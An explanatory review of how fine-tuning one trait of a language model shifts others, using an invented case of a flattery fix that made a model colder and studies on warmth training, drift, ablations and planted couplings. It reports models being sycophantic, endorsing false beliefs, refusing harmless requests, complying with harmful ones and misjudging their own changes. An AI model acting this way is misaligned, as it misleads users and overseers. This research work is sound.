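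The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* reports an error by the warm version of a model when asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model said he had killed himself in Berlin, but the warm version said that many people believed he had escaped and that declassified US documents supported the idea.

The researchers also tested questions with an added sentence that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model, or high or low stakes. The gap between warm and original models grew most, to 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness. It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed deference or admiration towards the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

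The study tested agreement with false beliefs by adding statements such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. With these statements, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 6.8 points without a false belief or any emotion, so the extra tendency to agree accounts for roughly 4 points. With both a false belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

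### What the controls rule out

Warmth training could have increased errors for reasons unrelated to warmth. The researchers tested several of them.

| Control | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General tests of knowledge and mathematics | Similar scores, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on knowledge | Training damaged the models' abilities in general |
| Harmful requests | Warm and original models refused at similar rates | Training weakened the models' safeguards in general |
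| Answer length | Warm answers were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for this leaves an increase of 6.99 points | Shorter answers leave out correct information |
| Cold style, same conversations | Errors ranged from 3 points above the original models to 13 below | Any training on these conversations causes errors |
| Warmth requested in a system prompt | Smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy | The effect comes only from fine-tuning |

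The results on general tests and harmful requests make broad damage unlikely, at least in the four larger models. Length is a minor factor, since each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower.

The cold training is the most important control, but it is weaker than it looks because coldness may itself change the error rate. The researchers used it on three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Suppose that training on these conversations in any style causes drift that adds 4 points to the error rate, that warmth adds another 3.4, and that coldness removes 4. The warm models' error rate would then rise by 7.4 points and the cold models' would stay the same. Those results would be close to the actual ones, but more than half of the warm models' increase would have come from drift.

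The cold version of GPT-4o was also trained at less than half the learning rate of the warm version, because cold training was unstable at higher rates. The lower rate alone may have made the cold version drift less. For the open models, the warm and cold versions had the same training settings.

When users stated false beliefs, the system prompt reduced accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. Training drift cannot explain this drop, because the experiment involved no training. The prompt could still have affected accuracy for other reasons, such as its length.

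All five models date from 2024. Current models may respond quite differently, so the 7.43 points should not serve as a forecast for a new release.

### A reply with a neutral version

Shi and colleagues argue that the damage comes mainly from the training data, not warmth. They rebuilt the conversation dataset as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and used it to train three models of about 8 billion weights each. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites.

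Training on the original replies lowered test scores as much as training on the warm ones, and often more. On a mathematics test, for example, it lowered a DeepSeek model's score by 27 percentage points, compared with 23 for the warm version. Four of the tests used the same datasets as the *Nature* study, giving 12 comparisons across the three models. The warm version scored lower than the neutral one in only 4 of these and tied with it in one.

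The reply to the *Nature* study seriously challenges the claim that warmth alone caused the errors. But the warm models in the *Nature* study kept their mathematical ability, while two of the three neutral models in the reply lost 14 and 27 points. Training that damaging could hide a smaller effect of warmth. The reply also used a different measure for the disinformation dataset.

The effect of sadness in the *Nature* study still needs explaining, because general damage would not obviously grow when a user is sad and shrink when a user is deferential. However, when Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to their own test questions, all six models they tried became slightly more resistant to sycophancy. The effect of emotion may depend on the models and the wording.

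Warmth training probably makes some models less accurate and more agreeable, but it's unclear how much of the 7.43 points comes from warmth itself. Running a neutral version of the *Nature* study's training, with the same models and settings, would answer this better than either study has.

### Dose, reversal and repetition

The evidence that two traits are linked is stronger if changing one more also changes the other more. Ibrahim and colleagues saved copies of the open models at eight points, from half a pass through the training data to ten passes. Warmth rose steeply for the first two passes and then levelled off. But the researchers compared errors only between the original models and the copies saved after two passes, so the study doesn't establish that errors followed the same curve.

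Shi and colleagues ran a graded test, using prompts to vary warmth. GPT-4o-mini's score on a mathematics test fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as the instructions went from minimal to extreme warmth. Llama-8b did not follow this pattern. With the warmth instructions from the *Nature* study, its score on the same test rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it reason, but its score on medical reasoning halved. Prompts in a graded test should therefore be similar in length and detail, so that warmth is the main thing that varies.

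In the invented case, the company could measure flattery and warmth in copies of the model saved during training. If both fall gradually, the traits may be coupled, but drift also builds up during training and could produce the same pattern. Across 237 runs, Hunter and colleagues found that the other traits tended to change more in runs where the trained trait changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.45. A better design keeps the amount of training constant and varies the share of examples that teach candour. Kaplan similarly varied the share of harmful medical advice.

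A stronger test is to push the trait in the opposite direction by training another copy of A on *more* flattering replies. If flattery and warmth are coupled, warmth should rise. If B's coldness is drift, this copy should become colder too, because drift does not depend on the target. The test works only for scores that can move both ways. A's warmth score of 70 can rise or fall, but its 4% refusal rate can hardly go down, so the company would learn little about refusals.

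Swapping the trained and measured traits is different from reversing the direction of the change. The *Nature* study increased warmth and measured agreement, whereas the company reduced flattery and measured warmth. Both trained models on sample answers, and with that method, the effect of one trait on a second is a poor guide to the effect of the second on the first. Hunter and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between predicted and actual effects with this method, compared with 0.56 with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for showing a trait. How much a company can infer from studies of the opposite link therefore depends partly on how it trained its model.

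Repeating the experiment on other models helps rule out a quirk of one of them. All five models in the *Nature* study, from four developers, became less accurate. But they were all trained on the same conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be warmer. If GPT-4o also softened some corrections, every model could have learned to soften corrections directly from the examples. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, nearly 6% of the full set could still have been faulty. Repeating the experiment with a second, independently written dataset would address this.

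### Moving the traits apart

The best evidence on whether less flattery leads to less warmth, the direction that matters for B, comes from current models. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight of them in simulated conversations of five user messages and five replies. They scored sycophancy in 390 scenarios and, in another 110, whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and respected the user's choices. A reply could fail on either measure without failing on the other.

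An instruction in the system prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models and made all eight colder, five of them by a statistically significant amount. In GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% of scenarios, while failures to respond properly to the person rose from 1 to 17 of 110 scenarios. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to respond properly to the person rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

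This looks like the pattern in the complaints about B, but the prompt also included an instruction to use a neutral tone, and some of the coldness came from following it. The researchers tried other wordings on four models. A three-sentence prompt about accuracy made three of them colder, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder, so the tone instruction was probably not the whole cause.

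The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked models to be firm about facts and warm in proportion to what the user had shared. On the four models they tested, sycophancy failures fell by roughly half or more, and coldness stayed at or below its original level. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 8.2%, and Gemini's to 24.9%. The accuracy prompt had lowered sycophancy further, so some of the trade-off remained. The researchers also tuned the new prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so the results show what is possible but are not an independent test.

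The traits don't always go together, even without special prompts. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had similar sycophancy rates, 26.2% and 27.4%, but Grok failed to respond properly to the person in 26.4% of the relevant scenarios and Astra in 0.9%.

There is less evidence from training. Shi and colleagues trained models on replies whose tone suited the task, warm for emotional support and firm when the user was wrong. Afterwards, Llama-8b resisted sycophancy in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%, and its counselling quality score rose slightly. In a related experiment, they trained three models on replies that were warm whatever the task, and none became more sycophantic. But those models were already sycophantic in more than 93% of cases before the training, so there was little room for an increase.

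In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. The announcement gave no figures. It described the changes as subtle, and a small increase in warmth might cause a rise in sycophancy too small for a modest test to detect. OpenAI's examples of the new warmth were phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", which it said were not flattery. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company had not explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. If flattery includes undeserved praise, "Great start" in reply to a hopeless business plan would be flattery.

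If one trait can change without the other, the two may still be linked, since keeping the other steady may take extra effort. But B could then have become honest without becoming cold. The company can test this by rewriting its candid training replies in a warm tone, keeping every criticism, and training a new copy of A on them. If flattery falls as before and warmth stays near 70, the curt style of the original examples probably made B cold. If warmth falls anyway, the company can rule out that style as the main cause, but not general training drift.

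## Comparing the shift with what unrelated training produces

In the invented case, B refuses more harmless requests than A by 5 percentage points, and its answers score 18 points lower on the warmth scale. This co-movement is not yet evidence of coupling, because B has also had more training than A. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, though less than a small set of harmful examples does. Training in candour might likewise make a model colder for reasons unrelated to candour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) calls this a confound for any fine-tuning experiment and compares all its models with a common fine-tuned baseline.

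For the company, copies of A trained on neutral data provide that baseline.

### Making the neutral copies

The copies should start from the same snapshot as B and train on the same prompts, with the same number and length of examples, learning rate and number of passes, so that only the content of the examples differs. The amount of training should match B's whole round, including the safety examples, because drift builds up as training goes on. Training towards an opposite trait, like the cold-style control in the warmth study, is not neutral.

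It is easy to match the prompts but harder to match the answers, because whoever writes the answers has traits too. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on plain answers from three other models, with no instruction to show any trait. For two of the three, Llama's traits shifted towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. For the third, the correlation was only 0.38, no better than chance.

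Training on A's own answers avoids this problem but may change the model too little to be a fair comparison. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, traits mostly stayed constant or faded. When they continually trained a model to prefer its own outputs, its traits could grow stronger.

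Suppose that another model wrote the company's candid replies. The options then compare as follows:

| Who writes the neutral answers | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A | Brings in no other model's habits | A hardly changes, so the test underestimates drift |
| The model that wrote the candid replies, without the instruction to be candid | Brings in the same habits as the fix did | That model may be blunt anyway |
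| Some other model | Easy to arrange | A picks up habits that B never met |

The second option is usually best. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues used similar controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, misbehaves on unrelated prompts. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no rise in misbehaviour. But they ran each control only once, so the results do not show how much a second run might have differed.

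Reading the examples does not reliably show whether they are neutral. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking training sets, each with about 150 examples, whose effects a reader would not expect. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When machine-learning researchers read 64 of the sets and guessed what each would do, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. Because the search was designed to find such sets, the total does not measure how common they are in ordinary training.

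Most of these datasets caused more than one behaviour, and some effects vanished when the researchers trained on the same data again. The company should therefore use several neutral datasets and repeat the training that produced B. If a second version of B is as warm as A, the first version's lower warmth may be due to chance variation between training runs.

The spread of results from unrelated training matters as much as their average. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on number sequences or worked mathematics problems and tracked how likely each model was to name a particular animal as its favourite during training. The data had no intended connection with animals, yet the probabilities rose, fell or briefly spiked. On the mathematics data, the average change was only −0.17 percentage points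 because the ups and downs largely cancelled. The probabilities also fluctuated more for animals that a model already favoured, by about 0.7 points for each extra 10 points of starting probability.

A trait that starts high may therefore need more neutral runs than one that starts near zero. The brief spikes are also a reason to measure every copy at the same stage of training as B.

### Twenty-four traits in three models

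Hunter and colleagues measured drift and spillover on a much larger scale. Spillover is their word for shifts in traits other than the one they were trying to raise. They used Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-3-Super-120B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The last is a *base model*, which has had pre-training but not the later training that makes a model an assistant. They measured 24 traits, including sycophancy, agreeableness, caring about the user and power-seeking.

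The researchers raised one trait at a time, using up to four methods: describing the trait in a system prompt, putting eight sample answers in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 sample answers, and rewarding the trait through reinforcement learning. After each attempt, they measured all 24 traits. They left out the 24 of 240 attempts that did not clearly raise the intended trait. They also lowered seven of the traits by fine-tuning.

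If *X* is the trait they tried to change and *Y* is another trait, then:

spillover from *X* to *Y* = *L*(after) − *L*(before)

*L* is the model's score for *Y*. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers turn each rating *s* into ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* = (*s* + 0.5)/101, and average the results over the test prompts. They then divide by the standard deviation across prompts, so that different traits share a scale. The logarithm stretches the ends of the 0 to 100 range, where a small change in the rating can mean a large change in behaviour. A rise from 2 to 6 counts about six times as much as a rise from 50 to 54.

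The measure would be unreliable if the test for one trait also picked up others. To limit this, the researchers wrote a high and a low answer to every question and scored both on all the other traits. If the two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, they removed the question and had a model rewrite it. This process, which they call cross-scoring, reduces the overlap but does not eliminate it, because a question could stay if its answers differed too much on only one unintended trait.

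In a typical run, the other traits shifted on average about a quarter as much as the intended trait, and this ratio was similar for every method and model. By that standard, B's warmth seems to have changed a lot relative to its flattery, but the company would have to convert both changes to the same scale before comparing them.

The researchers also fine-tuned three copies of each model on datasets with the same structure as the others but no intended trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved traits about half as much as typical spillover. They made a second estimate of drift by averaging the shifts in a trait across all the runs aimed at other traits. For three traits in Qwen3.5-9B, the two estimates were:

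| Trait | Average shift when training aimed at other traits | Average shift after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Both estimates have the same sign in each row, but neutral training produced only a fifth to a third of the shift. Neutral copies can therefore understate the drift that comes with a real fix, possibly because examples that teach a trait lie further from the model's usual answers and so change the weights more.

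The average from other runs also predicted spillover better than the neutral runs did. For supervised fine-tuning, its rank correlation with the measured spillover was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for the neutral runs, even though it used no information about the trait being trained. Spillover in other models trained on the same trait reached 0.71, so the choice of trait matters, but less than a single before-and-after comparison would suggest.

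Some apparent links between traits may therefore be mostly drift. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models. In Qwen3.5-9B, runs aimed at other traits raised compliance by 0.56 on average. The two figures cover different sets of models, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the comparison makes 0.84 much less surprising.

Drift may also help explain why supervised fine-tuning had such asymmetric effects. The effect of training one trait on another had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect. If almost any training makes a model care less about its user, then training for many traits will lower care, whatever effect training for care has on those traits. Other asymmetries look specific to a pair of traits. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty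 and humility almost unchanged.

Each combination of trait, method and model ran only once, so any single link could be partly due to chance. The averages over many runs are more reliable. One model judged all the answers. A second model closely agreed with it on a sample (a rank correlation of 0.92), but people made only spot checks. Supervised fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness or caring about the user in either assistant model, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of making an assistant warmer that way.

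### Where drift leads

In Qwen3.5-9B, trait scores tended to drift back towards those of the base model. Across the 24 traits, the correlation between the drift and the difference between the base model's and the assistant's scores was 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. For the neutral runs, the correlation was 0.43. Hunter and colleagues suggest that further training of any kind undoes some of the character that the model acquired when it became an assistant.

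The company could use this to make a quick forecast. It presumably still has the base model that A was trained from and can measure how warm that model is. If the base model is much colder than A, almost any further training will probably make A less warm. The evidence for this comes from one model, so the forecast can't replace neutral runs.

Training a model back to its earlier behaviour does not simply undo the first round of training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses the theory that fine-tuned models are "elastic" and tend to return towards their pre-training state. In its experiments, models were trained in one direction and then back until their behaviour scored as it had at the start. They still gave the first round's examples a higher probability than the original model did, and the difference generally grew with the length of the first round. A pull towards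 the pre-training state cannot by itself explain this difference.

Drift can also mislead someone who looks for couplings inside a model. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues compared the internal activity of a base model with that of 24 fine-tuned copies. In all 276 pairs of copies, the two changes from the base model pointed in broadly similar directions, because a shared component accounted for about half the size of each change. Someone who didn't remove this component could have concluded that every trait was coupled to every other.

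### Subtracting drift in the invented case

The company trains three copies of A on different neutral datasets and replays the 400 harmless prompts. Refusals rise by 2, 3 and 4 points, an average of 3. For B:

shift beyond drift = 5 − 3 = 2 points

95% interval = 2 ± 1.96 × 1.5 = −0.9 to 4.9 points

The standard error of 1.5 comes from the original replay, so using it here assumes that the differences between B and the neutral copies vary from prompt to prompt about as much as the differences between B and A did.

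The interval already includes zero, and it treats the 3 points of drift as exact. In fact, another neutral copy might have drifted more or less. The three results have a standard deviation of 1 point, which gives this 95% range for a fourth:

3 ± 4.30 × 1 × √(1 + 1/3) = −2 to 8 points

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread. B's rise of 5 points is well inside the range, so the company can't tell B from another neutral copy on this measure. Even ten neutral runs with the same average and spread would give a range of 0.6 to 5.4, which still includes B's rise.

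In the same three copies, warmth falls by 1, 2 and 3 points, an average of 2:

shift beyond drift = 18 − 2 = 16 points

95% interval = 16 ± 1.96 × 1.2 = 13.6 to 18.4 points

By the same calculation, a fourth neutral copy should score between 3 points higher and 7 points lower. B's fall of 18 points is far outside that range. Drift would explain 2 of those points, and the scorer's reaction to missing praise could account for another 1.8, which would leave about 14. If training for a trait causes three times as much drift as neutral training, as it did for caring about the user in Qwen3.5-9B, drift would explain 6 points instead of 2, but most of the fall would still need another cause.

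The results therefore support coupling for warmth but not for refusals. Coupling could still add a few points to the refusal rate, but the company has no good evidence that it does. The company also has yet to rule out two other explanations for the change in warmth. The safety examples may have caused it, which the company can test by removing parts of the update, or the candid replies may have directly taught the model a curt style.

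The company's neutral copies also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, so the earlier guess that drift would probably not explain extra refusals was wrong. That guess was based on Qwen3.5-9B, and A may drift differently. Refusing harmless requests is also a separate trait from refusing harmful ones. Another possibility is that the model that wrote the neutral answers was overcautious. If the same model wrote the candid replies, it is correct to subtract its influence.

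### Training for a similar trait instead

Neutral data teaches neither candour nor any other trait, so comparing the fix with it can't show whether the untargeted trait moved because the model learned candour or because it learned any new trait. A *selectivity test* separates these possibilities by teaching a copy of the model a different trait, using the same prompts and the same amount of training. If the untargeted trait moves only when the training teaches candour, general drift is a poor explanation.

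Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, ran this test on couplings they had created themselves. They first trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviours, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. The researchers then trained the same models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, in this case the rubber-duck style.

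Both models tested, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and both models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It appeared in 0% of answers after training on either the documents alone or the questions and answers alone.

The second control is especially useful because it rules out direct teaching. If the rubber-duck answers had contained hints about friendship, they should have affected even a model that had never read about Ducky.

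After giving Qwen3.5-9B the documents, the researchers then trained it on a similar behaviour instead of the character's own. The table shows the results, along with those of two further experiments.

| Character's first behaviour | Second behaviour | Second behaviour after similar training | Second behaviour with only a prompt for the first | Third behaviour at the end of a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
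| Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 56% | 100% |
| Is fascinated by quantum research | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% | 71% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 4% (like Mickey Mouse), 0% (like a schoolteacher) | 45% | 64% |

After training on the character's own first behaviour, the second appeared in 49% to 93% of this model's answers. After similar training, it never exceeded 10%. This is strong evidence because the runs differed only in the answers they were trained on. They started from the same weights and used the same kinds of questions, number of examples and settings. Drift should have affected all the runs, so it can't explain such a large gap.

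The result for the owl-lover is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers instructed the model that wrote the documents to include the claim that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. A model that learned this claim would avoid acacias after learning to love cats. The instructions for the other two characters contain no such rule about the similar behaviours, so those results are better evidence. Each percentage also comes from only ten questions with ten answers each, so the difference between 0% and 10% is uncertain, though there is little doubt about the difference between 10% and 49%.

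Couplings could also form chains. The researchers added documents that paired the second behaviour with a third. For example, some paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a present for classmates. No document described the first and third behaviours together, but training on the first alone, the rubber-duck style, still led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. Searching the training data for examples that combine candour with coldness could therefore miss the source of a coupling.

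System prompts could also cause the shift. When the prompt described the model as a cheerful rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of answers, although no prompt mentioned friendship. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. The rate also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 21% to 62% across three prompts for the quantum enthusiast.

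The experiment shows that couplings can exist and that these tests can detect them, but not how common they are, because the researchers planted each one with documents that made up half of the first round's text. Any link between candour and coldness in a commercial model would have to come from much more varied material. Perhaps blunt critics in books and reviews are often unfriendly, and models learn the association. But human patterns are only a rough guide. When Hunter and colleagues used correlations between human personality traits to predict spillover, the rank correlation was 0.32, and the predictions for cooperation were often in the wrong direction.

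### Testing B for selectivity

The company can train two more copies of A on the prompts from the flattery fix, one with answers that suggest practical next steps and the other with answers that explain things with analogies. The model that wrote the candid replies should write both sets of answers, keeping A's usual level of praise. If these copies lose 2 to 6 points of warmth and a fresh copy trained on the candid replies loses about 16, the loss is specific to the candid replies. If all three lose about 15, the drift estimate from the neutral runs was too low.

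A selective result would still not prove coupling, because curt wording found only in the candid replies could also produce it by teaching coldness directly. Hahm and colleagues could rule out direct teaching because they had a model without the planted link. The company has no version of A that it knows to lack a link between flattery and warmth, so rewriting the candid replies in a warm tone is still necessary.

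That rewriting could hide a link between the traits, because warm, candid replies could themselves teach warmth strongly. A similar effect may have occurred in the reverse version of Hahm and colleagues' experiment, which trained on the second behaviour instead of the first. The first behaviour then appeared in 100% of answers for the owl-lover and 97% for the quantum enthusiast, but in none for Ducky. The answers discouraging friendship were serious in tone, and training on them may have suppressed the rubber-duck style. If warmth stays near 70 after the rewriting, the company has a good fix, but the traits might still be weakly linked.

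### When outsiders cannot train the model

Outsiders with only API access to A can start with system prompts. They can ask pinned A for honest criticism in one prompt, without mentioning tone, and for practical steps or analogies in others of similar length, then compare A's warmth under each. This tests selectivity without training, so drift in the weights can't affect it. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the effects of system prompts had a rank correlation of 0.58 with those of supervised fine-tuning and 0.52 with those of reinforcement learning. If only the prompt for honest criticism made A colder, coupling would be more plausible, though A might also have interpreted "honest" as "harsh".

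If the provider lets customers fine-tune A, outsiders can make neutral copies. Researchers outside OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way for the warmth study. If the provider doesn't allow it, outsiders can train open models on candid and neutral replies they have written or generated. They won't have the company's data, so the result can only show whether models in general tend to become colder when trained to be candid.

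Outsiders who saved answers from several earlier snapshots can also check whether warmth usually fell after updates with other aims. If it fell 2 or 3 points each time, that would resemble drift, and a sudden fall of 18 would stand out. This comparison is much rougher than one with neutral training, because the earlier updates had their own targets, data and sizes.

Public fine-tuned models can serve as a reference group. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 versions of two open models from the sharing site Hugging Face, fine-tuned for various purposes, often unrelated to safety. They sent each version 1,523 harmful requests and compared its compliance with the original model's in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They classified each shift as safer, riskier or largely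 unchanged. The published scores don't cover warmth or refusals of harmless requests, but the researchers list the models, so others can download them and test those traits with their own prompts. They would then know whether a shift of 5 or 18 points is unusual among fine-tuned versions of those two models.

Asking B whether it has changed is not a useful shortcut. Yoshida and colleagues asked fine-tuned versions of two open models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. Among the versions held back for testing, those of one model gave the right answer 13% of the time and those of the other 29%, while random guessing would have scored 33%.

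## Separating the fix from the other changes shipped with it

Drift explains only a small part of B's coldness, but the new safety examples could have caused the rest. Two snapshots can differ in two traits for unrelated reasons, and comparing the finished snapshots can't show whether that happened.

Commercial updates often contain many more changes than B did, and they can follow each other quickly. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT.

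### Retraining with one part missing

An ablation can separate the fix's effects from those of the other changes. The company can retrain A with every change except the fix, or with only the fix. In both cases, neutral examples replace the training examples that were left out.

Leaving out the fix and adding it alone give the same answer if the parts of the update act independently. If they don't, the answers can differ completely. Suppose a company trains a model by reinforcement learning, and the main reward deducts 1 point from a flattering reply. Three new changes each add 0.4 points to the same reply:

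with one change: −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 points

with two changes: −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 points

with three changes: −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 points

Training discourages flattery unless all three changes are in place, in which case it encourages flattery. Each change therefore looks harmless when the company adds it on its own, but looks like the sole cause when the company removes it from the full update, because removing any one of them stops the flattery. The company needs both tests to see that the combination is responsible.

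*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation that closely resembles the case of B. It used Tülu 3, which Ai2 made by training Llama 3.1 further on data that it published in full. When someone asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model could reply that he had not invented it. The researchers suspected a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back and be less sycophantic. About 250 of these prompts teach it to correct false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane.

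They retrained the model with different numbers of these corrections, and with and without the whole dataset. Using fewer corrections reduced wrong denials, as did leaving out the whole dataset, so training against sycophancy did have a side effect. Adding questions about true inventions, with correct answers, also suppressed the wrong denials. The model had apparently learned to deny anything phrased as a question about an inventor, and a better balance of examples largely prevented that. The researchers reran only the supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the effect after full training is uncertain.

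### When no single example is to blame

Searching the data for cold or flattering replies, without retraining, can miss the cause of a change. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo 3, another open model, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other.

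Almost all the pairs came from two sources of equal size. In one half, the preferred answer always came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a small one. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the GPT-4.1 half alone produced less than half of the original increase. Training on the Qwen half alone produced a rate of 35%, higher than training on both halves together. The effects of a dataset's parts therefore don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole.

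The researchers then swapped the labels on the Qwen half, so that training favoured the small model's answers, and the rate fell to 0.6%. This result is unusually clean because the prompts and answers stayed the same. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test, and OLMo 3 had evidently learned from that difference.

Yet hardly anything in the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports the same problem with filtering. If the company deleted the candid replies that looked cold and B stayed cold, the remaining replies could still be the cause.

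Which part of the training appears responsible for sycophancy also depends on the measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of three open models, including OLMo 3, before and after this kind of preference training. On a test where the user objects up to four times with increasingly elaborate arguments, OLMo 3 gave in only slightly more often after the training, 63.8% of the time compared with 60.5% before. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

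*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for such disagreements. Every base model in the study already deferred to claims in the question, while dropping an answer after an objection mostly arose in later training. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because both figures for OLMo 3 come from tests in which the user objects. The test with the longer series of objections may have left less room for an increase. In any case, the company should keep its definition of warmth fixed throughout an ablation.

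### Cheaper tests and failed ones

Retraining a large model to test every change that might explain the complaints is expensive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common compromise. Its developers trained smaller models on a mixture of half data from the previous large run and half data from the source they wanted to test, to spot unwanted interactions before the next large run. But a dataset that makes a small model cold when it supplies half the examples may have no noticeable effect on a large model when it supplies 2% of them. Small runs are good for choosing which changes to investigate, but the company should confirm the main result at full size.

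An ablation can also break the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that collapsed into calling its tools over and over after all the auxiliary terms were removed from its reward, and the run had to end early. Nobody could tell from such a model's warmth score how the missing terms had affected warmth. So the rebuilt version of B should pass the usual ability tests before anyone compares its traits.

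A developer's list of changes may be incomplete, because a training run can include a reward that nobody intended. OpenAI discovered that some of its reinforcement learning had accidentally graded models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, although its policy is to avoid this. The affected releases included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant models. OpenAI found no clear harm to its ability to monitor the models' reasoning.

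### What outsiders can infer

For a closed model, only the developer can run these tests. Release notes can at least list possible causes, and they have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety page for an update that October, has sections on training data, refusals, hallucinations, mental health and deception. Such results can help establish which traits changed, but linking a change to a part of the training still requires an ablation.

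Comparing successive updates can serve as a rough substitute. Suppose an earlier update in the invented case had also added safety examples but no flattery fix, and warmth had barely changed. The fix would then be the more likely cause of B's coldness. This inference is weak if the two sets of safety examples differ much, or if the company left other changes out of its notes. Several updates with the same pattern would be more convincing than one.

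Researchers can run proper ablations on open models, but only if the developer has published the training data as well as the weights. Even then, they may be unable to repeat the training exactly. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reports that the public dataset for reproducing one OLMo 3 model changed after training had finished. Tülu 3's preference data also contains answers from many other developers' models, so removing one dataset may remove traits learned from several models at once.

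### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o much more flattering combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

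The separate trials do not show that the changes were harmful only in combination, like the three in the arithmetic above. Each change could have looked good by itself simply because OpenAI's release evaluations included no test for sycophancy. The new reward alone might have made the model much more flattering, and the model could still have passed every test.

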